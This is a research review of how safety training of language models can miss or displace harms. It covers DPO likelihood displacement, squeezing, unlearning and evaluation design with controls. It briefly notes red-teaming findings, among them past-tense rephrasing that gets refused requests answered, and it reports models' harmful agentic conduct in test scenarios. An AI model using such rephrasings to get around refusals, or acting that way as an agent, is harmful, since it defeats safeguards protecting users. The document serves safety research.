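# Red-teaming for harms that safety training data leaves out

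## What does it mean to test for harms that safety data does not name?

Developers train large language models in stages, and in the later stages they use examples of harm, such as a request for a forged document paired with the refusal they want. These examples, along with ratings from people or other models, make up the model's safety data. No safety data covers every harm. Some researchers test how a trained model handles the harms that its safety data omits, and fewer ask whether the training made any of those harms more likely.

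### Where harmful examples enter training

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction errors. Türkoğlu (2026) explains this and the later stages plainly in *Large Language Models*. Harmful material already enters during pretraining, unlabeled. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) treats toxic and biased writing as inevitable in any collection that uses all the available text. Simply filtering out unsafe text may leave the model unable to handle unsafe requests.

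In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. The example answer to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, so the data need not contain the harmful answer.

Unsafe answers do appear in preference training, where the model learns from comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Its scores are then used to train the language model to give answers that people would rank highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need the second model. It takes pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The rejected answer is a negative example, meaning one the model is trained to avoid. *How I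 Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training, had a model answer each harmful prompt three times. Where the model produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the preferred answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. If a kind of harm is missing from the prompts, this method can't produce any pairs for it.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use much less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, pretraining the underlying model took 3,640 units of computation, fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60.

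The safety data is in turn a small part of the later stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of their models. Fine-tuning for their seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples, of which 89,642, or 4%, came from three safety collections. The same collections supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts for DPO, about 6%. The rejected answers in DPO came from a much weaker model, so each pair marked one answer as worse without identifying a specific harm. A last stage of reinforcement learning used roughly 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and had no safety category. The model's average on a set of safety tests still rose in that stage, from 67.7 to 70.7, perhaps because some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an earlier project that had also supplied the safety prompts.

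Because of this borrowing, the harms that Olmo 3 was trained against were largely the ones that earlier compilers had thought to include. One of the three collections, WildGuardMix, has a training set of 86,759 items, which *WildGuard* (2024) assembled from machine-written prompts, real conversations with chatbots and older annotated sets.

### Why red-teaming starts from a list

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the term from the US military of the 1960s, where the "red team" was the side that modelled Soviet behaviour, to computer security.

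Most red-teaming of language models begins with a list of harms because testers have to know what would count as a success. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, recommend that every exercise have a specific goal, a clearly defined task and a measure of the result. Testers can take such goals from a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories. For example, the taxonomy behind AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations and specialist advice on health or money, according to a table in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026).

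Automated red-teaming relies even more on lists of harms. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a system for testing assistants that operate other software. The system starts from a target harm, such as an unauthorised action, and works backwards through a graph of 914 tools to build a scenario that could lead to it. The classifiers that flag bad answers also depend on such lists, because their makers train them on existing datasets that cover only certain kinds of offensive reply.

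Letting testers choose what to test is not enough to find the harms that safety data leaves out. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with a broad brief and limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Harms that take more work to provoke may then go untested.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that nearly all the automated methods fix their target requests in advance. They then gave one attacking model 45 versions of the instructions and tested the resulting attacks on five target models. Changing the area of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model did (1.31). The experiment covered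 three areas of harm and used models in place of human testers, so the exact factors may not carry over to other exercises, but the conclusion that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" hardly depends on them.

### Named, unnamed and adjacent harms

A harm is named if the safety data contains examples of it. Otherwise it is unnamed, even if the developer's published policy forbids it. The unnamed harms together form the complement of the safety data, and there are far too many to test them all. Most of the research deals with adjacent harms, which are unnamed harms close to a named one. They can be close in at least five ways.

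Suppose the safety data contains requests for a forged sick note, each with a refusal. A request for a forged landlord's reference is adjacent by topic. A request for the same sick note is adjacent by wording if the user asks how people used to phrase such notes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting a refused request into the past tense was often enough to get models to answer it.

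Setting matters because a model working as an agent uses tools to act, rather than only writing as it does in a chat. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent may do no harm by generating and saving a sensitive picture, or by using an email tool, and still do harm by emailing that picture to the wrong person. Safety data made of chats has no example of that last step. According to *teaching claude why*, when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was chat without any tool use.

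Adjacency by victim comes up in research on bias. The BBQ benchmark is a large set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman both teach preschool, and the question is which of them is the good teacher. The text gives no grounds for an answer, so the correct choice is "not answerable". If the training data contains only questions about gender, an unfounded guess based on someone's physical appearance is an adjacent harm.

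The last kind of closeness is between open and hidden forms of the same harm. A model may stop insulting a job applicant but still mark the application down and give a neutral-sounding reason. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) proposes that safety interventions generally move risk from overt harmful output, which benchmarks catch, to forms that benchmarks rarely measure. It compares this to the finding that drivers drove more aggressively once the law required them to wear seat belts. The comparison can help testers decide where to look, but a finding about drivers is weak evidence about language models.

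### Displacement, gap and transfer

Suppose evaluators ask a model the same questions before and after safety training. The training cuts a harm named in the safety data from 40% of the answers to 5%. A related harm that the data does not name appeared in 20% of the answers before training, and its rate afterward could be lower, unchanged or higher.

| Harm | Before training | After training | Outcome |
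|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | 40% | 5% | the intended fall |
| Adjacent harm, if it rises | 20% | 30% | displacement |
| Adjacent harm, if it stays put | 20% | 20% | gap |
| Adjacent harm, if it falls | 20% | 10% | transfer |

Training against a named harm can also make an unnamed harm more or less likely. An increase is called displacement, and a decrease is called transfer. A gap is an unnamed harm that training left about as likely as before.

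An evaluator who tests only the finished model cannot tell how training changed the rate of a harm. Suppose the rate is 30% after training. That is displacement if the rate was 20% before training, a gap if it was 30%, and transfer if it was 60%, since training then halved the harm. The past-tense result has this limitation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested finished models, so they showed that harmful answers could still be elicited, but not whether refusal training had made those answers more or less likely.

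Outside testers often can't compare a model before and after a training stage, because developers of open-weight models normally release only the final version. Fully open releases are the exception. Ettinger and colleagues also published the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so anyone can run the same test before and after each stage.

An overall average can mislead even when the evaluator has both figures. With equal numbers of questions on the two harms, the combined rate in the displacement case falls from 30% to 17.5%, while the rate of the adjacent harm rises by half.

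Protection can transfer to harms the data does not name, sometimes on a large scale. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats, in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma, reduced the model's rate of "agentic misalignment" (harmful conduct while working as an agent in test scenarios) to zero. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar transfer across topics. Its method screens fine-tuning data using a model trained on harmful examples, and it still protected against privacy harms when none of those examples were about privacy. That protection came from the screening, though, not from training against a named harm.

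### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that safety data leaves out some harms is weaker than the claim that safety training increases some of those harms because the data left them out.

The weak claim is easy to support. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 were in English only, and very few recorded natural conversations with users. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older sets and presumably inherited omissions from them. Most of the 144 are for evaluation rather than training, and the private data of large companies may well be broader, but it would still be surprising if any of it were complete.

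The strong claim also requires a measurement from before the safety training and a comparison showing that the omission made the difference, for instance with a model whose data did include the harm. Without these, there could be other explanations. Anthropic considered two explanations for its models' misconduct as agents. Either later training had accidentally rewarded the misconduct, or it came from pretraining and later training had failed to discourage it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely correct, which makes this case a gap in the later training.

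A rise can also have a duller cause. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found examples in Olmo 3's post-training data that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and worse results on safety benchmarks after the DPO stage. A harm that grows for this reason grows because the data taught it. (Ettinger and colleagues' own safety average for the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model rose slightly during DPO, from 65.8 to 67.7, so the direction seems to depend on the test or on the model.)

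Some evidence points towards the strong claim, but it concerns harms that the training was supposed to cover. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a Llama model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They call the cause likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability during training and other answers gain it. The result shows that training a model to refuse can make it refuse less often, but it leaves open what happens with harms outside the data.

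In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models only on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on nine attributes before and after. Combined scores improved for most attributes, but on questions that gave too little information for an answer, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. This is a measured rise in a harm the training data did not name, though only in small models and on multiple-choice questions. The study did not test whether adding physical appearance to the training data would have prevented it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias had both good and bad effects on others, so harm moving from one bias to another is at most one possible outcome.

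The subject has no settled name, and its literature is spread across several fields. Theorists of preference training study likelihood displacement, and fairness researchers use the term "bias spillover" for changes in one bias after training against another. Researchers who study refusal generalisation measure how far a learned refusal extends beyond the requests in the data, and they often test only finished models. Others study benchmark coverage, meaning how much of the range of harms a test set such as AIR-Bench contains, and they need not run a model. Researchers in the first two areas can detect displacement because they compare a model before and after training, but studies in the other two will usually miss it.

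## How can penalising one answer make another harmful answer more likely?

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and these probabilities sum to one. When training makes one answer less likely, at least one other answer has to become more likely. Developers hope this will be a refusal, but a penalty on a harmful answer doesn't specify what should replace it, so the probability can move to a different harmful answer that isn't in the safety data.

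### One training step by hand

Real models write an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a choice between four complete answers. The model gives each answer $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose one step of training lowers $\log p_y$, the log probability of a penalised answer $y$. The slope of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the score of $y$ itself, and $-p_j$ with respect to the score of any other answer $j$. A step against the slope, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets its size, therefore changes the scores like this:

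$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j \ \text{ for every other answer } j$$

Every other score rises by the learning rate times that answer's current probability. The likeliest unpenalised answer gets the largest increase, and an unlikely answer gets almost none. Here is the result with a learning rate of 1:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
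|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.69 |
| Adjacent harm | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Another answer | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 |
| Named harm (penalised) | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.12 |

The penalty works well in this case. It cuts the probability of the named harm by more than half, and the probability of the refusal rises by slightly more than the probability of the named harm falls.

If the adjacent harm instead starts at 0.50 and the refusal at 0.15, the same penalty on the same answer raises the adjacent harm to 0.69 and does not raise the refusal. The two cases differ only in which of these answers was more likely before the step.

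(A learning rate of 1 is large, and it exaggerates the contrast. At 0.1, the answer that starts at 0.15 would creep up to 0.151, while the leader would go from 0.50 to 0.52.)

Penalising an answer that is already rare can also shift probability from the refusal to another harmful answer. Suppose the adjacent harm has a probability of 0.60, the refusal 0.30, another answer 0.09 and the named harm, which is being penalised, only 0.01. One step at a learning rate of 1 changes these to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The adjacent harm gains about eight percentage points, although the penalised answer had only one to lose, and most of the gain comes from the refusal.

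### Squeezing in language models

Penalising one answer can make another more likely, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a simple model that outputs a single token, they prove that the probability of the penalised answer falls and that of the most likely remaining answer rises. They also report, as looser tendencies, that likely answers gain probability while unlikely ones lose it, and that the effect is stronger when a few answers already hold most of the probability, as is common in pretrained models, or when the penalised answer was unlikely to begin with.

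They then looked for the effect in six small language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers and tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The preferred answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely.

To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland fed each preferred answer to the model token by token and recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked next token at each step. Over eight passes through the data, the log probability of these top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the log probability of the answers it was teaching more slowly, from −130 to −90. The top-ranked tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes start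 repeating phrases after long DPO training.

The answers in these experiments came from existing datasets rather than from the model being trained, so the model was already unlikely to produce many of the rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when developers sample both answers from the model itself. If they are right, taking Olmo 3's rejected answers from a weaker model was riskier than sampling them from Olmo 3 itself.

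The four-answer example also leaves out something that can protect against adjacent harms. Its scores move independently, while a real model computes all its scores from the same weights, so a change to one answer affects similar ones. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training example on the model's answers to some other prompt as a product of three terms:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$$

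Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push from the training example, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two cases, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities summing to one. In a small image classifier, for instance, training on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

Penalties also transfer to similar answers. Paraphrases of the rejected answers fell in probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred answers, although neither kind appeared in training. A penalty on forging a sick note should therefore also make forging a landlord's reference less likely, to the extent that the model represents the two requests alike. Similarity to the penalised harm lowers an adjacent harm's probability, but squeezing raises it if that harm is the most likely remaining answer. The theory gives the direction of each effect,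 but a developer would have to measure the adjacent harm to know which is larger.

### What DPO does and does not constrain

DPO never uses a penalty alone. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, training reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

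$\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ scales the gap.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02. The preferred answer goes from twice to ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. Together the two answers have lost 0.38 of the probability, and the loss doesn't restrict which other answers gain it, so another harmful answer can become more likely.

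This is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues measure as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers. They at least partly disagree with Ren and Sutherland, who had proposed squeezing as the cause, and the four-answer example shows why.

If the scores can move independently, a DPO step raises the score of the preferred answer, lowers the score of the rejected answer by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. Raising the preferred answer's score cancels the squeezing. In the bad starting point used earlier, the adjacent harm has a probability of 0.50, the refusal 0.15 and the named harm 0.30. Raising the refusal's score by 1 and lowering the named harm's by 1 increases the refusal's probability to 0.38, while the adjacent harm's falls to 0.47. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer never becomes less likely in this simple setting.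 In real models it often does become less likely, so their explanation has to include how the model's internal representations change.

### When "No" over "Never" produces "Yes"

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with one token saying whether it agrees. They briefly fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, then trained each with DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens, using different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

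| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

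The preferred token lost probability in every case. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case, gained probability and the model's reply hardly changed, which Razin and colleagues call benign. When the two tokens meant nearly the same thing, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability, which they call catastrophic. They found similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning or replaced DPO with IPO, a related method that aims for a gap of fixed size.

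A model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores a list of the same length for every token. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden embedding, which is large when the two point the same way. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stored list has two entries: (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). A move in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2, as the training intended, and the big winner is "Yes". The subtraction removed most of what the two negative words have in common, namely that they are negative. (The example keeps the stored lists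 fixed, whereas real training changes them too.)

### A score for risky pairs

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

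Each $h$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first few tokens of an answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. It is zero when the two sums are identical and negative when they are at right angles. The higher the score, the more DPO is expected to lower the probability of the preferred answer.

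The derivation simplifies by treating the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly, describing only the immediate direction of change, and setting many coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models tested.

The CHES score nevertheless predicted likelihood displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring groups made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring groups made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a way to spot risky pairs, did not predict displacement.

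Razin and colleagues' theory also covers datasets with several prompts. Training on one pair can make the preferred answer to a different prompt less likely, and this effect grows with the similarity between the two prompts' hidden embeddings. The second prompt doesn't seem to need to be in the training data, so training could also affect answers involving an adjacent harm. However, the effect can also make the preferred answer more likely, and Razin and colleagues didn't test it on harms the data doesn't name.

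### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues' most safety-relevant experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests in many categories. They started with two models that already refused most of these requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each model answer every request twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred. If both answers were of the same type, another model picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

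The Llama model's refusal rate on the training requests fell by more than half, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test requests. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

This happened because the models were already fairly safe, so both answers in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. DPO then had to make one refusal more likely and a very similar one less likely, as in the smaller example of "No" over "Never". The updates to whatever the two refusals had in common largely cancelled out, and probability moved to answers that complied. After training, the model complied with some requests that it had originally refused both times.

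When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, the refusal rate fell about as much as it had with the full data. Choosing the preferred response in these pairs at random made little difference.

They tried three ways of preventing the fall:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Refusal rates rose above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the rates fell again.
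- They added a fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. This prevented the fall, but refusals increased less than with the filter.
- They replaced the models' own answers with answers from a varied set of models that people had labelled. The preferred answers became more likely, and the refusal rates did not collapse.

The length adjustment is necessary because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. The filter also discards at least 85% of the data, so less training may explain some of the damage avoided, though not the rise in refusals. The practical lesson is to use pairs whose answers clearly differ, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where each pair has one refusal and one unsafe answer.

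The extra compliance was with requests the models had trained on and others from the same collection, so the experiment shows a mechanism that could cause displacement but does not show a rise in an unnamed harm.

The models were also small, at two and eight billion parameters, and the theory covers only DPO and closely related methods. Razin and colleagues don't claim the problem is universal, and they point out that many developers have used these methods successfully.

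### Displacement without a loss of safety

Newer experiments show that the same fall in probability can be harmless. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, first on general instructions and then on a public set of safety preferences. In the case they plot, a Gemma 2 model, DPO clearly lowered the probability of the preferred answers. Yet across the models, DPO was among the best methods at reducing the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, on four red-teaming benchmarks. It also made answers worse in general and led the models to refuse more harmless requests.

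The high rate of needless refusals suggests that much of the probability the preferred answers lost went to other ways of refusing. It apparently did not go to compliance, though Cherednichenko and Klypa don't trace where it went. The data probably explains much of the difference between their result and Razin and colleagues'. Cherednichenko and Klypa took their pairs from an existing dataset, while Razin and colleagues generated theirs with models that usually refused in both answers.

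The attack success rates are averages over many kinds of request, so they could hide a rise in one unnamed harm. But they show that a model does not necessarily become less safe when the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that DPO improves a model's writing despite causing displacement.

### Weakening the penalty

Most proposed remedies limit how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, especially when that answer is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared several of them on a 410-million-parameter model. The figures below are changes in the log probability of a whole answer.

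| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The last column is relevant to unnamed harms. Ordinary DPO made unrelated answers far less likely, while the model's top-ranked answer gained 5.9. If harmful answers behave like the others, squeezing would suppress most unnamed harms and promote at most the one or two that already ranked near the top. Testers looking for displacement should therefore start with the answers the model was most likely to give before training.

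Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, computes the probability the model currently gives each rejected answer and shrinks that answer's part of the loss once the probability is very low. The gap between preferred and rejected answers ends up smaller than with DPO, but the preferred answers become more likely. They also became more likely when Gate-DPO was combined with the other losses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, use nearly the same idea for models that describe images, including one with 72 billion parameters. Their method scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for DPO. That suggests the remedy is useful at a larger scale, though a better caption score is only indirect evidence about squeezing.

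Ren and Sutherland propose extended fine-tuning, in which they fine-tune the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when the penalty begins. In their tests, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time after four rounds of DPO. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, the method did not help the preferred answers. Using it in safety training would also mean first teaching the model to give the harmful answers, which is a clear drawback.

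Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, keeps the probabilities of both answers in a pair close to where they started and pushes less on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In their tests, its attack success rate was close to DPO's, and it led to fewer needless refusals. Removing the push against bad answers would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that in DPO the push away from rejected answers complements the push towards preferred ones, and that later in training it helps shape how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

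### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers, so it can have the same problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, the model answers a question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained almost no probability, and sometimes lost some. The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives the conditions that make it worse for models that use a search tool. Penalising wrong answers does more damage when the model already gives them a low probability, which matches Ren and Sutherland's account,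 and when their internal representations resemble those of correct answers, which matches Razin and colleagues'.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, connect squeezing to a loss of variety. They trained a mathematics model with GRPO and measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem was correct. This success rate did not rise steadily with more training, which they attribute to probability concentrating on the answer that was already most likely. To counter this, they alternate GRPO with phases in which the model learns to imitate a sample of its own attempts that favours unlikely ones. On one benchmark, this raised a small model's 128-attempt success rate by 10 points, to 63.3%.

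An unlikely attempt may be a correct solution in mathematics but the harmful answer on a harmful prompt, so developers could not use this remedy for safety training without changing how it selects attempts. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a more selective approach. It identifies tokens in a wrong answer whose penalty would also make correct answers less likely, and does not penalise them. Average scores on mathematics tests improved for several models. All of this work concerns correct and incorrect solutions, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure harm.

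### Rephrasings that rise when the original falls

The closest match to an unnamed harm comes from research on unlearning, where developers try to remove particular facts, such as private information, from a trained model. Many unlearning methods only lower the probability of the listed answers. Unlike DPO, they have no preferred answer to counteract the squeezing, so the four-answer arithmetic applies to them more directly.

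Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, studied this on a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In one example, the model was meant to forget the answer that a writer typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. A widely used unlearning method reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked the question again, the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

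To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and tracked those probabilities during training. The most likely answers were also closest in meaning to the listed ones. As the probability of the listed answers fell, the probability of the likely alternatives at first rose under both methods tested. With the cruder method, the model later broke down and produced nonsense, while with the other, the probability of the alternatives stayed high.

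Li and colleagues then sampled the model's most confident answers to each question and penalised those too. Both the original answers and the likely alternatives became less likely. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, against 0.53 for the earlier method and 0.62 for a model trained without the material. With 10% to forget, the advantage shrank to 0.64 against 0.63 for the earlier method.

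This is a small version of the comparison that the strong claim requires. An answer missing from the penalised list became more likely during training, and adding such answers to the list stopped the rise. But the missing answers differed from the penalised ones only in wording, and gave away the same fact in reply to the same question. They were much closer to the penalised answers than, say, a privacy violation is to a threat.

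How much penalising one answer promotes another harmful one probably depends on the model's other likely answers. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw effect" for single tokens. In a Llama 2 model with several likely tokens, suppressing the most likely one made the second more likely, and the second could be just as sensitive. In a Gemma model with only one likely token, suppressing it spread the probability over more or less random tokens, and the model became incoherent instead of revealing something else.

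## How can an evaluator show that safety training caused a harm to rise?

To show that safety training raised a harm, an evaluator has to compare the trained model with the same model before training and with a copy that went through similar training without the harm examples. The evaluator needs the copy because almost any further training can change how often a model gives harmful answers.

### Before, after and a control

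The evaluator saves a copy of the model before safety training. After training, both versions answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the same judge model labels all the answers. Each prompt should get several answers, because a language model's output is partly random.

Temperature, the main sampling setting, controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the results barely vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so also changes the behaviour under study. A harmful answer that a model gives one time in ten may never appear at zero, and the evaluator would then miss a rise to one time in five.

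The evaluator trains another copy of the starting model as a control, for the same number of steps but with ordinary prompts and answers in place of the harm examples. Suppose the rate of an adjacent harm rises from 20% to 30% in the safety-trained copy and from 20% to 26% in the control. Then only four of the ten percentage points can be due to the harm examples.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of ordinary training can be. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on four datasets and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to attack prompts. The last column gives what they predicted before training.

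| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some about safety | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions, none about safety | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

The second dataset had no harmful or safety content, yet the unsafe rate rose by about four points. Without a control, an evaluator who saw the same rise after safety training could easily blame the harm examples.

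The choice of control data also affects the result. Secure code raised the rate more than insecure code did, and the results for the three harmless datasets differed by up to six points. The control data should therefore resemble the safety data in format and length, and two different controls would be safer than one.

### Predicting the shift from the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried to predict these shifts without training the model. They run each training example through the original model and record the hidden embedding at the last token. Averaging over the examples gives one summary of the dataset, $h_f^{(l)}$, for each layer $l$ of the model. They then add this summary to the hidden embedding $a^{(l)}$ while the original model answers the test prompts:

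$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h_f^{(l)}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If the altered model gives more unsafe answers, the evaluator predicts that fine-tuning on the data would also increase unsafe answers. For Qwen3-14B, this method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

For the data without safety content, the method correctly predicted a rise in the unsafe rate, but it predicted a rise of more than 11 points, to 52.10%, when the actual rise was 4 points. It also predicted the smallest rises for the two code datasets, which had the largest. Fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate in all four cases, so these results don't show whether the method would identify data that makes a model safer. In a separate test of the model's preferences, the method predicted that fine-tuning would raise the rate at which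 the model named New York City as its favourite place from 75.8% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3.4%.

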